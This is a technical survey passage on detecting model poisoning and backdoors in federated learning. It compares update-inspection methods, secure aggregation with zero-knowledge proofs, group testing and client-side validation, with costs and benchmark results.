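Testing 20 models on 100 examples is quick, but constructing the examples is slow. The server does this only once, but it takes 75,000 to 150,000 training steps, because SafeFL repeats the construction step 5,000 to 10,000 times with 15 training steps each time.

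### Forecasting a client's next update

The server can also compare a client's update with that client's earlier ones. In *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues (2023) propose FLANDERS, a method that assumes honest training is more predictable than poisoning. To test this assumption, they followed one honest and one malicious client for 50 rounds while training a model on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For all four attacks they tried, the honest client's successive models shared significantly more information with each other than the malicious client's did.

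The server arranges the models it receives in round $t$ as the columns of a matrix $\Theta_t$, with one row per parameter and one column per client. It forecasts this matrix from the previous one:

$$\hat\Theta_t = A\,\Theta_{t-1}\,B$$

The matrix $A$ describes how parameters influence each other from one round to the next, and $B$ does the same for clients. The server chooses both so that the formula reproduces recent rounds as closely as possible. When the real models arrive, each client's anomaly score is the squared distance between its column and the forecast:

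$$s_k = \lVert \theta_k^{(t)} - \hat\theta_k^{(t)} \rVert^2$$

The server keeps the clients with the lowest scores and passes their models to any averaging rule. Before fitting the formula again, it replaces each rejected client's column with that client's previous model or with the global model. Otherwise a persistent attacker would gradually shift the forecast toward poisoned models.

With 10 million parameters, $A$ would have 100 trillion entries. Gabrielli and colleagues therefore forecast only 500 randomly chosen parameters, which reduces $A$ to 250,000 entries. An attacker who knows exactly which 500 parameters the server uses can defeat the method.

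In the main experiments on FLANDERS, all 100 clients took part in every round, and 20 of them were malicious. On four image data sets, FLANDERS identified every attacker and no honest client under three of the four attacks. Against the fourth attack, which searches for the most damaging update, precision (the share of rejected clients that were malicious) was 100 per cent on one data set, 58 per cent on another and 13 per cent on the remaining two. Random rejection would have achieved 20 per cent. Precision equalled recall (the share of attackers caught) in every test, which normally happens only when the server rejects exactly as many clients as there are attackers. The results therefore probably reflect a cut-off that a real operator could not know.

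FLANDERS can work even when most clients are malicious, which is unusual. With 80 attackers among 100 clients, plain averaging reached 11 to 21 per cent accuracy on MNIST, and adding FLANDERS raised this to between 75 and 84 per cent. However, the method is designed only for untargeted attacks, and it needs clients that take part repeatedly. When a client is new, the server has no history to forecast from, so it uses the distance between the client's model and the global model, which is the norm of the update. On a fleet of phones where few clients take part in consecutive rounds, FLANDERS would therefore do little more than measure the size of each update.

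attestedFL belongs to the same family despite its name. It watches how each client's updates develop over time and uses no signed evidence from the device.

### Learning a profile of honest updates

*GShield* learns what variation is normal in a "safe" phase of 5, 10 or 15 rounds, during which it assumes that no client is malicious. In each of these rounds, the server takes only the last layer of every update, measures the angles between clients and splits the clients into two clusters. It treats the larger, denser cluster as honest and records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the similarities within it. After the safe phase, it accepts client $k$ only if

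$$\frac{|\text{sim}_k - \mu|}{\sigma} \le z$$

where $\text{sim}_k$ is the client's similarity score and $z$ is a threshold. With a mean of 0.80, a standard deviation of 0.05 and a threshold of 2, for example, the server would accept scores from 0.70 to 0.90. It would also reject an update that resembled the others too closely.

The tests used 50 clients with non-identical data, half of them taking part in each round, and attackers who flipped labels. The key measure was the share of examples from the attacked class that the model still classified correctly. With a quarter of the clients malicious and five safe rounds, this share on a set of network traffic data was 77 per cent for *GShield* and below 0.3 per cent for Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and FLAME, which clusters updates by angle, clips the ones it keeps and adds random noise. On pictures of clothing the gap was much smaller,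 with 92 per cent for *GShield* and 81 to 89 per cent for the others.

In all these runs, the attackers waited until the safe phase ended. A safe phase of 15 rounds takes up almost a third of a 50-round training job, and an attacker present from the start can help define what counts as honest. Inspecting only the last layer can also miss an attack, because a client that writes its own update can keep that layer looking normal and hide the changes in earlier ones.

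### Combining several kinds of evidence

An attacker can adapt to any single test. FedMAST, which Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026) describe in *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, therefore scores each update in several ways. The server calculates 22 features, including the norm, the direction, the share of the change in each part of the network and the statistical shape of the numbers in individual layers. It then expresses each feature $x_k$ as a deviation from the round's median:

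$$z_k = \frac{x_k - \text{median}}{1.4826 \cdot \text{MAD}}$$

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance from the median. Like a standard deviation, it measures spread, but a few extreme clients barely change it.

The server computes three scores from these deviations. One measures how far an update differs from the others in the round, and another how far it differs from updates accepted in the past. The third covers pairs of features that an attacker would find hard to disguise together. For example, if an attacker keeps the whole update small by concentrating the change in a late layer, the energy in that layer rises. The server combines the two deviations as $\sqrt{z_a^2 + z_b^2}$, so two moderate deviations of 2.5 produce a joint score of about 3.5. It normally rejects a client if at least two of the three scores exceed their thresholds.

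A separate score for each client adds up small shifts in the structure of its updates across its appearances. This score alone can lead to rejection, but only after the client has appeared five times. When a round looks suspicious, the server combines the remaining updates with the coordinate-wise median instead of the mean and leaves the round out of its history.

In the experiments, the separate drift score proved necessary. One backdoor attack aligns each layer of the malicious update with the honest direction. The drift score flagged 89 per cent of these updates, while none of the other three scores flagged more than 1.8 per cent. For another attack, the other three scores each flagged every update and the drift score flagged none. When Subramanian and colleagues removed the drift score, the success rate of the aligned backdoor rose from 1.2 to 24 per cent.

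FedMAST held six backdoor attacks to success rates between 0.9 and 2.6 per cent in tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, with 100 clients, ten of them in each round. Under the existing defences that Subramanian and colleagues chose for comparison, the rates were 85 to 100 per cent. These runs started with a history from 50 attack-free rounds. In a test without that history, the server accepted the malicious updates in the first two rounds and the backdoor reached about 20 per cent success, but FedMAST rejected all 98 later malicious updates.

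The server must also recognise returning clients, at least by a stable pseudonym. That weakens privacy, and an attacker who can register under a new name starts with a clean record. Subramanian and colleagues have not tested that case.

### What a common benchmark found

Researchers who introduce a defence usually choose which attacks and competing defences to test it against. Zhang and colleagues tested 17 defences against 15 attacks under the same conditions. They covered 2,040 combinations by using two datasets (MNIST and CIFAR-10), two training procedures, and data distributed both identically and non-identically across clients. Eight of the attacks were model poisoning attacks intended to ruin accuracy. The other seven were targeted and used poisoned data, sometimes along with manipulated updates.

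The table shows some of their averages. DnC finds the direction in which the updates differ most and discards the updates that lie furthest along it.

| Method | Accuracy under model poisoning, MNIST | Same, CIFAR-10 | Success of targeted attacks, MNIST | Same, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62% | 57% | 77% | 58% |
| Norm clipping | 78% | 65% | 76% | 55% |
| Krum | 58% | 60% | 29% | 9% |
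| Coordinate-wise median | 73% | 69% | 42% | 55% |
| FLTrust | 92% | 72% | 19% | 46% |
| DnC | 83% | 70% | 53% | 18% |
| FLAME | 77% | 67% | 22% | 18% |

No method is best in every setting. FLTrust protected accuracy better than any other defence in the benchmark, helped by server data from the same distribution as the clients' data. On CIFAR-10, however, nearly half of the targeted attempts against it still succeeded. Krum was good at stopping targeted attacks, but under model poisoning on MNIST it did slightly worse than plain averaging. Norm clipping, proposed as a defence against backdoors, hardly reduced the success of targeted attacks.

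Almost every defence performed worse when clients' data were not identically distributed. Zhang and colleagues varied the mix of labels from client to client and found that, under model poisoning, FLTrust kept an average accuracy of about 80 per cent, while the next best defence kept about 66 per cent. On MNIST, with clients sending an update after every training step, accuracy fell from 94 to 55 per cent for FLAME, from 92 to 52 per cent for the median and from 95 to 88 per cent for FLTrust.

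Krum again limited targeted attacks but lowered the model's ordinary accuracy. With the same training procedure on CIFAR-10 and non-identical data, it held those attacks to 9 per cent success, but ordinary accuracy was only 45 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for plain averaging. Krum had reached 73 per cent on identical data. It discards all but one update, which reduces accuracy only a little when every client has the same kind of data but a great deal when each has something different to contribute.

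As the share of attackers rose from 10 to 48 per cent, accuracy under model poisoning fell by about 35 per cent with Krum and about 20 per cent with FLAME, but by only about 1 per cent with FLTrust and DnC.

### Computing time and delay

Zhang and colleagues also measured computing time, using a small network on MNIST. Krum, the median and similar statistical methods took 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging. DnC took 735 times as long. DeepSight, which tests each client's model on up to 20,000 random inputs, took 1.7 million times as long. Averaging is so fast that a method taking 50 times as long may still finish in a fraction of a second.

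*GShield* reports absolute times, apparently for a single aggregation with 25 clients. Across its four data sets, aggregation took 0.002 to 0.04 s with the median and trimmed mean, 0.12 to 0.36 s with *GShield*, 0.22 to 0.71 s with Krum and 0.40 to 1.86 s with FLAME. FedMAST added 2.7 s per round with ten clients and a model of only 270,000 parameters.

The estimates below are for the reference deployment, with 20 clients and 10 million parameters. They assume one processor core and the same speed as before, 1.9 billion multiplications a second. The extra traffic is zero in every row.

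| Method | What the operator must supply | Added round time | First round in which it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | A size limit | 0.1–0.2 s | 1 |
| Krum | A maximum number of attackers | 1 s | 1 |
| FLTrust | Clean, representative data at the server | 0.2 s | 1 |
| FLANDERS | Clients that return; a cut-off | Under 0.1 s | 2 |
| *GShield* | Honest first rounds | Probably under 1 s | 6–16 |
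| FedMAST | Stable identifiers; ideally an attack-free history | 2.7 s to about 200 s | 1 with a history, 3 without |

FLTrust's figure assumes that the server trains its reference update while the clients are training. Fitting FLANDERS's forecast takes very roughly 12.5 billion multiplications, or about 7 s, but it uses only past rounds, so the server can also do this while it waits for the clients. FedMAST's upper figure assumes that its running time grows in proportion to both clients and parameters. Adding 200 s would more than triple the 79-second round, so an operator should time FedMAST on the real model before using it.

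Krum's computation time grows with the square of the number of clients, which is why 6,500 clients would take more than a day. The server can reduce this by comparing only part of each update. If it compares only the last layer, and that layer has 10,000 parameters, the same 21 million pairs take under two minutes. Krum also needs more memory than a plain average, because the server must hold all the updates at once instead of adding each one to a running total and deleting it. Holding them takes 800 MB for 20 clients and 260 GB for 6,500.

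Methods that use a client's history may be slow to detect an attack even if they are quick to compute. If the server draws 20 clients per round from a pool of 1,000, each client appears once every 50 rounds on average. FedMAST's drift score needs five appearances, so it would take about 250 rounds to become active for a typical client. The aligned backdoor that only this score detects could succeed before then.

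### Honest clients who resemble attackers

The most serious drawback of update inspection may be that it excludes honest clients. Dou and colleagues ran several detectors on non-identical data with no attack, so every rejection was a mistake. Across five image data sets, FLTrust rejected 11 to 25 per cent of the clients and FLAME rejected 35 to 44 per cent. FLDetector, which like FLANDERS predicts each client's model from earlier ones, rejected 32 to 48 per cent. At FLAME's rate, the reference deployment would discard seven to nine of 20 honest updates in every round. DeepSight, the slowest method in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, rejected at most 8 per cent.

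Some of the study's other figures appear inconsistent. One version of SafeFL keeps only the clients whose error is at or below the median, which should exclude about half of them, yet the study reports 92 to 99 per cent accuracy for this version when there is no attack. Under attack, the published false-alarm and miss rates match the overall accuracies only if the two rates are swapped.

FedMAST made fewer mistakes, but they fell repeatedly on the same clients. Across the six main attacks, it rejected between 4 and 24 per cent of honest updates. Five clients' data sets made up only 6.5 per cent of honest appearances but a third of these rejections, and the server rejected updates from them 69 per cent of the time. In a test with more unequal data, five clients had 83 per cent of their updates rejected. Their mix of labels was close to the average, so an operator could not have identified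 them by looking for lopsided data.

The model's overall accuracy fell just slightly during the attack, from 95.7 to 95.3 per cent, so an operator who watches only that figure will not notice that the monitor has effectively excluded a group of users. Counting rejections per client would reveal this, as long as the server can recognise returning clients.

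## Detecting poisoning when individual updates are hidden

Krum, FLTrust and other update-inspection methods work only if the server can read each client's update. Many operators prevent this because an update can reveal the data used to compute it. The server can instead require a cryptographic proof about each hidden update, compare the summed updates of different groups of clients, or test only the finished global model.

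### Why operators hide updates

An update can leak the data a client trained on. Suppose a model predicts a number by multiplying each of two inputs by a weight and adding the products to a constant. A client trains on a single example with inputs 3 and 7, and the prediction is 0.5 too high. With a standard measure of error, the gradient for each weight is the error times the input, which gives 1.5 and 3.5, and the gradient for the constant is the error itself, 0.5. Anyone who sees these gradients can divide the first two by the third to recover 3 and 7. When a client trains a model with several layers on many examples, the contributions of the examples mix, and recovery becomes harder and less complete.

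AEPD and EDPS expect reconstruction to succeed for only a fraction of the training data, but they warn against assuming that updates are anonymous. An attacker may also be able to tell whether a particular record was in the training data, or learn more by watching a client's model change over time. The two authorities say the organisation responsible for the data must assess at the outset, case by case, whether anyone could extract information about an individual from what the clients send. If so, they say the updates need safeguards, such as secure aggregation, trusted execution environments and added noise.

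The same document recommends looking for outliers among the clients' updates to counter data poisoning. It describes defences that test local models and remove the poisoned ones as the most promising trend. An operator who adopts ordinary secure aggregation cannot follow this advice, a problem the two authorities do not discuss. Domingo Ferrer (2025), in *Privacy and Security in Machine Learning*, presents it as a direct conflict between security defences, which look for outlying updates or a worsening model, and privacy defences, which hide updates in sums or noise. Official texts do not settle the matter. The AEPD and EDPS document says it is not an EDPS policy position, and NIST offers its taxonomy of attacks as guidance.

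### What secure aggregation takes from the monitor

In the reference deployment, a server with secure aggregation can read only one list of 10 million numbers per round instead of 20 lists. It cannot calculate the norm of a client's update, so it cannot clip that update. It also has no pairs of updates for Krum to compare and no client histories for FLANDERS or FedMAST. It can still identify which clients took part.

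Secure aggregation also does not check what clients submit. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) notes that it protects only confidentiality and cannot stop malformed or adversarial updates. A malicious client can hide its update with one mask and declare another, so that the masks no longer cancel and the sum is meaningless.

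Special protocols still allow some comparisons between clients. In *FedGT*, Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2023) describe an earlier protocol that reveals only the distance between each pair of updates, which is all Multi-Krum needs. They consider it unclear whether the distances leak further information.

### Proving that a hidden update is small

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) uses such proofs to enforce a size limit on updates that the server cannot read.

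The client first makes a commitment to each number in its update. A commitment fixes a number without revealing it. For a number $w$, the client picks a random $r$ and computes $g^w h^r$, where $g$ and $h$ are public. Multiplying two commitments produces a commitment to the sum:

$$(g^{w_1}h^{r_1})(g^{w_2}h^{r_2}) = g^{w_1+w_2}h^{r_1+r_2}$$

The server multiplies all the clients' commitments, uses secure aggregation to remove the combined random part, and obtains the sum of the updates. The proof refers to the same commitments that the server multiplies, so a client cannot prove something about a harmless update and then submit a harmful one.

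The limit can apply to the largest number in the update or to the update's norm. For the update (3, 4), the largest number is 4 and the norm is 5. To prove a limit on the norm, the client must also prove that each number is small, because the arithmetic starts again from zero when it reaches a certain large prime. If that prime were 101, the update (10, 1) would have a sum of squares of 101, which would count as 0 and pass any limit.

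If a proof fails, the server discards the update and can identify the client that sent it, but if the masks do not cancel, RoFL has to abandon the round. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) adds a way to remove the offending clients and finish the round, so a malicious client can influence the result only by choosing numbers within the permitted range.

#### What a size limit stops

Lycklama and colleagues tested the norm limit on handwritten digits and small photographs. Without it, a single attacker chosen for one round could install a backdoor by multiplying its update by 30 or 100. Limits of 4 and 5 stopped the attack, even when the attacker knew the limit and optimised the update to stay within it.

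One attacker then took part in every round. With a limit on update size, the success rate of backdoors on common inputs, such as green cars labelled as birds, stayed below 10 per cent. Backdoors on rare inputs still worked. After 75 rounds the model read European-style sevens as ones half of the time, and after 500 rounds it labelled Southwest Airlines planes as trucks half of the time. Few honest clients have such pictures, so their updates do little to correct the error. Adding a pixel pattern to common pictures made them behave like rare ones, so the classic backdoor with a fixed trigger can also survive a size limit.

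This may explain why norm clipping barely reduced targeted attacks in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. Lycklama and colleagues still consider the limit valuable, because an attacker would have to control more than 1 per cent of a large fleet to be chosen consistently. That argument is convincing for phones but not for a hospital consortium, where every client takes part in every round and a single compromised hospital could therefore attack in every round.

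The limit must also suit honest clients' updates, because a tight limit slows training and a fixed one becomes too loose as those updates shrink. Lycklama and colleagues set it to 1.5 times the median of the norms that clients report. Clients do not have to prove that their reports are true, since the median tolerates false values from up to half of them, but the server learns each reported norm.

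#### Checks other than size

*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) supports any check on a single update that can be written as additions and multiplications with public parameters. Each client splits its update, and a proof that the update passes the check, into shares and sends a share of each to every other client. A single share reveals nothing, but the clients can verify the proofs together, under the server's supervision, and add up only the shares of valid updates. A poisoned update that fails the check is therefore excluded without stopping the round.

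Roy Chowdhury and colleagues' guarantee that honest updates stay in the sum applies only to updates that pass the check. They assume that a client whose update would fail has no incentive to take part, since it can run the public check itself. The dialect speaker from the first section might then leave training without the server recording a rejection.

*ByzSFL* (2025) applies the same idea to FLTrust. Each client calculates its own trust score and proves that it did so correctly. It needs the server's reference update to do this, so an attacker can study that update too.

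*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) has each client rescale its update to a standard norm and commit separately to the original norm. In the basic version, the aggregator checks the rescaled norm, so the check works only if the aggregator does not collude with clients. An extension replaces this check with a proof. Because the numbers are rounded, the proof can show only that the norm is close to the standard value. The design can also use special signatures to stop one client from submitting several updates, an attack that a size limit on each update would not detect.

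Like attestation, even a proof that the client executed a training step correctly, which is possible but expensive, would accept flipped labels.

#### Bytes and seconds

Proofs are expensive because the client has to do cryptographic work for every parameter.

| System | Parameters | Upload per client | Client computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL, limit on the largest number | 262,000 | 51 MB | 154 s on a fast machine, 477 s on a slow one |
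| RoFL, limit on the norm | 262,000 | 75 MB | 157 s on a fast machine, 514 s on a slow one |
| Armadillo, both limits | 16,000 | 0.66 MB | 15 s |

The same 262,000 parameters take up about 1 MB without protection. RoFL's server also needs 19 to 20 s per client to verify the proofs and combine the commitments. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) reports less than 80 s of client computing for 250,000 parameters. EIFFeL took 2.4 s per iteration for a digit classifier with 100 clients, but Ma and colleagues calculate that each client's work grows with the square of the number of clients, which makes EIFFeL impractical for phones.

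Exchanges between server and clients can add more delay than computation does. The version of ACORN that removes cheating clients typically needs 9 to 13 exchanges, while Armadillo needs three. In simulations with 1,000 clients, Ma and colleagues found that Armadillo took 37 to 55 s and ACORN took at least 203 to 341 s, mostly because ACORN's server had to wait for slow clients more often.

RoFL can save computing time by checking only a random sample of parameters, which the server selects after the clients have committed to their updates. If 0.5 per cent of the parameters in a malicious update exceed the limit, a sample of $k$ parameters misses all of them with a probability of about $0.995^k$, which is about one in 100 million for 3,700 checks. In the tests with 262,000 parameters, sampling cut the client's time from 154 to 9 s and the server's from 19 to 3 s per client, but barely changed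 the upload. An attacker who exceeds the limit in only a handful of parameters will probably escape detection. Sampling does not work for the norm limit, because a single huge parameter can make the sum of squares wrap around.

The server can verify one round's proofs while clients train in the next, which sped up two of Lycklama and colleagues' tasks by 39 and 18 per cent. The server must not unmask the next round's sum until the earlier round's proofs have passed. Otherwise, a malicious client could alter the model so that the next round's updates reveal more about other people's data.

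All these systems need new client software to round the updates, commit to them and produce the proofs. They are therefore client-side instrumentation rather than client-agnostic monitoring, even though the server never reads an update. Unlike most client-side checks, proofs remain reliable on a device that the attacker controls, because altering the program does not let the attacker produce a valid proof of a false statement.

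### Finding a poisoner from group sums

Group testing was developed to find a few infected people among many by testing pooled samples. Xhemrishi and colleagues apply it to federated learning. The server assigns clients to overlapping groups, uses secure aggregation to obtain one sum per group, and tests each group's model.

Suppose there are six clients, and D is a poisoner.

| Group | Clients | Test result |
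|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | Clean |
| 2 | A, D, E | Poisoned |
| 3 | B, D, F | Poisoned |
| 4 | C, E, F | Clean |

D is the only client in both poisoned groups. The other five clients are cleared as honest because they appear in the unpoisoned groups, 1 and 4. The server can build the next global model from those two groups, with C counted twice.

Smaller groups make poisoning easier to detect because they dilute it less. If D shifts a parameter by −2.0 and the others leave it unchanged, the average moves by −0.33 in a group of six, −0.67 in a group of three and −1.0 in a pair.

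Overlapping groups also weaken privacy, sometimes by more than the group size suggests. Every sum in the example covers three clients, but the server can add the sums for groups 1 and 3 and subtract those for groups 2 and 4. The updates from A, C, D and F cancel out, leaving twice the difference between B's update and E's. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that, in general, overlapping groups give the same privacy as secure aggregation with $r$ clients, where $r$ is the smallest number of clients left in any combination of the group sums (2 in this example).

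| Grouping of the six clients | Suspects if D is the poisoner | Privacy equivalent to a sum of |
|---|---|---|
| One group of six | All six | 6 clients |
| Two separate groups of three | D, E, F | 3 clients |
| Four overlapping groups of three | D | 2 clients |
| Six groups of one | D | 1 client |

After identifying D as a suspect, the server can expose D's complete update if it asks the five cleared clients for another sum of the same updates. It would subtract that sum from the total for all six clients, which is half the sum of the four group totals. A wrongly accused client would lose its privacy this way.

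FedGT can't single out the poisoners when there are too many of them. If B and E are both malicious, all four groups fail, so FedGT clears no client and flags them all.

#### How well it works with real tests

Real group tests are also sometimes wrong. If group 3 had wrongly tested clean, A, D and E would explain the results equally well. FedGT therefore assumes each test is wrong 5 per cent of the time and calculates how likely each client is to be malicious from all the results.

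The server uses 100 examples of its own to measure the accuracy of each group's model, and it summarises each model's last layer in one number. It then clusters the groups by these two values and treats the cluster with the best average accuracy as clean. For targeted attacks, it uses the accuracy on the attacked class. An operator could identify that class by monitoring every class separately.

The main experiments had 15 clients in eight groups of four, with privacy equivalent to summing the updates of four clients. The server ran the group test only once, in the first or fifth round. On CIFAR-10, five malicious clients labelled horses as deer. Without a defence, the final model made this mistake for 38 per cent of horses. One version of FedGT reduced the figure to 5 per cent, close to the 4 per cent achieved when the server knew which clients were attackers. But it also excluded honest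 clients, and overall accuracy was 76.5 per cent, below the 78.1 per cent without a defence. Another version, which removes only as many clients as the estimated number of attackers, kept accuracy at 79.5 per cent, but the model still labelled 19 per cent of horses as deer.

The method had more trouble with skin images, which differed from client to client. About a fifth of the group tests gave the wrong result. When five clients labelled melanomas as harmless moles, the stricter version reduced the model's rate of making the same error from 39 to 18 per cent, but average accuracy across the classes fell from 60 to 55 per cent. Xhemrishi and colleagues note that some of the honest clients the method removed had data so unusual that it harmed the model.

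All the attackers poisoned only their data and were active when the server ran its test. An attacker who knows when a single test will run can behave well in that round. Repeating the test at unpredictable times would help, but it would weaken privacy, because a server that collects sums from many rounds can combine those too. Ma and colleagues cite research showing that a server can infer clients' data this way unless it carefully chooses each round's participants.

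### Testing only the global model

The server can also leave secure aggregation unchanged and test the combined model on data it holds, which is client-agnostic monitoring in the strict sense. This works well against untargeted attacks. In Xhemrishi and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 82 to 49 per cent when five of the 15 clients shifted all their labels by one class.

The targeted attack on horses was much harder to see in the overall figure:

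| Malicious clients out of 15 | Overall accuracy | Horses labelled as deer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.7% | 4.1% |
| 1 | 81.5% | 5.7% |
| 2 | 81.1% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 80.1% | 17.6% |
| 5 | 78.1% | 38.4% |

Horses make up a tenth of the pictures, so misreading an extra 34 per cent of horses as deer lowers overall accuracy by only about 3.4 percentage points. With 100 test pictures, chance typically shifts the measured accuracy by 4 points, so the server could easily miss even the attack by five clients. With 10,000 pictures the typical error is 0.4 points, which is small enough to detect five attackers but not one. Measuring accuracy separately for each class would reveal this attack much sooner.

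Any number of such tests can miss a backdoor that needs a trigger if no test picture contains the attacker's pattern. The server could instead search the model for hidden triggers, within the limits that NIST describes. BaFFLe also works with secure aggregation. Its clients test the global model on their own data, which gives the monitor a wider range of examples.

Testing the global model also cannot identify the attacker. Any client in the round could have caused a drop in accuracy, and if the server returns to the previous model, it discards the honest updates along with the poisoned one. Records of which clients took part in each round can sometimes narrow the search. If the server draws 20 clients at random from 1,000 for each round, an average of only 0.4 honest clients will have been in both of two suspicious rounds. This assumes that one attacker caused both drops and that accuracy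 fell in the same round as each poisoned update. The records don't help in a consortium where every client takes part in every round.

### What the methods cost in the reference deployment

For group testing, the server could place the 20 clients in a five-by-five grid with an empty diagonal and treat each row and column as a group, making ten groups of four. A single poisoner is the client where the failed row and column cross. The server cannot combine the group sums to isolate the updates of fewer than four clients. Two poisoners in different rows and columns can put up to two honest clients under suspicion.

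Each client takes part in two groups, so it uploads a second masked copy of its update, which adds 40 MB and 16 s. Testing ten models on 100 examples each takes about 10 billion multiplications if the model uses each parameter once per example, or 5 s at the speed assumed in the earlier estimates. Testing only the global model on 1,000 examples takes the same time.

The proof figures below scale up RoFL's measurements for 262,000 parameters on the fast machine by a factor of 38, assuming they grow in proportion to the number of parameters. They include 13 minutes of extra upload time and assume one server verifies all the proofs in sequence. More servers would shorten the verification.

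| Method | Change to the client | Added traffic per round | Added round time | Smallest sum the server can derive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL, every number checked | Commitment and proof software | 38,000 MB | 6 hours | 20 clients |
| RoFL, random sample checked | Commitment and proof software | 38,000 MB | Up to 1 hour | 20 clients |
| Group sums, ten groups of four | Takes part in two sums instead of one | 800 MB | 21 s | 4 clients |
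| Test of the global model | None | 0 | 5 s | 20 clients |

Detection delay depends on the attack. A proof exposes an oversized update in the round it arrives, but may never expose a patient attacker who stays within the limit. Group sums can identify a poisoner in the first tested round if the poisoning visibly affects the group's model. A global test detects an untargeted attack as soon as accuracy falls clearly, but may never detect a backdoor.

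Proofs are impractical for a model of this size. At the rate Bell and colleagues report, a minute of computing covers fewer than 200,000 parameters, so even the 4.2-million-parameter adapter would take more than 20 minutes. Armadillo is designed for small models, and Ma and colleagues tested it only up to about 16,000 parameters. An operator can make the proofs practical by training fewer parameters, but the model may get worse. When Lycklama and colleagues compressed an image classifier's updates from 273,000 numbers to 40,000, its accuracy fell from 85 to 82 per cent.

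The overhead of group sums is manageable, but the operator has to justify letting the server see sums of only four clients. AEPD and EDPS set no minimum group size, so the justification depends on a case-by-case assessment of what someone could extract from such a sum. If the assessment shows that every sum must include all 20 clients, an operator with a model this large can still test the global model but will need another source of evidence to detect backdoors.

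## Having clients test models on their own data

Clients hold recent, labelled examples of the inputs the model will receive in use, which the server usually lacks. A keyboard company's test set may contain no messages in a particular dialect, even though some of its users write almost entirely in that dialect. If the server sends a model to those users' phones, the phones can run it on local examples and return only the result. This lets the operator test the model on a much wider range of data without collecting any of it.

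Private data are also hard for an attacker to prepare for. An attacker who knows the server's test set can train a poisoned model until it passes. The attacker can do the same with data from the clients it controls, but it cannot check the model on other clients' data. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) relies on this gap in the attacker's knowledge for its defence.

However, validators may lie, and the models they receive may leak other people's data. Researchers disagree about how much an honest validator can notice if none of its examples contain the attacker's trigger. Andreina and colleagues expect a newly planted backdoor to cause some errors even without the trigger, on data the attacker did not have. Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022) think this assumption fails in practice, so *CrowdGuard* examines the model's internal calculations instead.

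### Sub-models and small panels of validators (2019)

If every client tests every other client's model, the reference deployment transfers an extra 15,200 MB per round. The scheme in *Shielding Collaborative Learning* avoids most of this traffic by averaging updates into sub-models first. The server could split the 20 updates at random into five groups of four, average each group, and send each of the five sub-models to three validators outside the group. The 15 downloads of 40 MB total 600 MB. If 15 clients test one sub-model each, the download takes 3.2 s.

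For each class of example, a validator reports only whether the sub-model classifies it correctly. It doesn't report a score, because a liar could submit an arbitrarily high one. The server then reduces the weight of any sub-model that draws objections:

$$c = \max\left(0,\ v\left(1 - \frac{4(r-1)^2}{(e-2)^2}\right)\right)$$

Here $e$ is the number of validators, $r$ is the number that object (at least one), and $v$ is the weight that remains after a single objection. With three validators and $v = 0.5$, one objection halves the sub-model's weight and two reduce it to zero. In a test with ten sub-models, one with a working backdoor, a weight of 0.75 left the attack intact, while 0.5 cut its success rate to about 15 per cent.

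Splitting the updates also disrupts model replacement. Suppose an attacker wants to move a parameter by −2.0 in a round with 20 equal clients, and so sends −40. In a sub-model that averages four clients' updates, this moves the parameter by −10 and makes the sub-model so inaccurate that any honest validator will notice. If the attacker sends −8 instead, the sub-model moves by the intended −2.0 and may look normal, but the average of all five sub-models moves by only −0.4. In the experiments, a poisoned sub-model did well on both the ordinary task and the backdoor only when the attacker's scaling factor matched the group size.

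Lying validators will find it hard to conceal an attack but fairly easy to sabotage honest clients. If four of the 20 clients are attackers and one of them is in the poisoned group, three of the 16 possible validators are attackers. The poisoned sub-model keeps its full weight only if the server picks all three, a 1 in 560 chance. For a sub-model made by four honest clients, all four attackers are among the 16 possible validators. If they object to everything, the sub-model loses half its weight 47 per cent of the time and drops out completely 14 per cent of the time.

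When data differ between clients, a validator can test a model only on the classes it has. Each client must therefore tell the server which classes it holds in sufficient numbers, such as more than 100 pictures of cars, and a hospital would thereby reveal which diseases it treats. The rarest class also limits the number of sub-models. If only two clients hold examples of some class, the server forms just two sub-models of ten updates each, which makes a single poisoned update harder to notice. The same two clients also have to do much of the testing.

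Validators see averages of only a few updates, so the server adds random noise to each sub-model to hide whether a particular client took part. Small amounts of noise did not noticeably reduce accuracy in the experiments. Clients must trust the server, which sees every update before averaging. If the server used secure aggregation within each group, it could probably apply the same test to the group sums, and each client's update would be hidden in a sum of four.

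The scheme's main weakness is that it evaluates models only by their accuracy. In 2022, Rieger and colleagues tested it against attackers who had trained their models to stay accurate and close to the global model. Nine of the 20 clients were malicious, and the backdoor worked every time.

### Comparing the new global model with earlier ones (2020)

BaFFLe, which works with secure aggregation, has each validator test the finished global model. For each class, the validator measures the share of its examples that belong to the class but get another label, and the share that are wrongly given the class's label, so ten classes produce 20 numbers. It then compares how each number changed from the previous model to the new one with how it changed between earlier models.

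Suppose the error for cars changed by −0.2, 0.0, 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points between past models, and the newest model changes it by 2.1. The distance from 2.1 to its two nearest neighbours, 0.3 and 0.1, averages 1.9, while the distance from those neighbours to their own two nearest neighbours averages 0.2. The ratio is 9.5, while an ordinary change would score about 1. BaFFLe applies a refined version of this ratio, called the local outlier factor, to all 20 numbers at once. The validator objects if the result is higher than the average for recently accepted models, and the server discards the new model if enough validators object.

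Andreina and colleagues tested this with ten validators and a limit of five objections, on CIFAR-10 and on a handwriting data set split among 3,550 clients. No validator held examples of the backdoor. With a history of 20 changes, the validators missed no attacks on either data set. They wrongly rejected 2 to 3 per cent of clean models on CIFAR-10 and none on the handwriting data. However, each setting was tested with only 15 attacks, three in each of five runs, so the results are still compatible with a true miss rate of up to 18 per cent.

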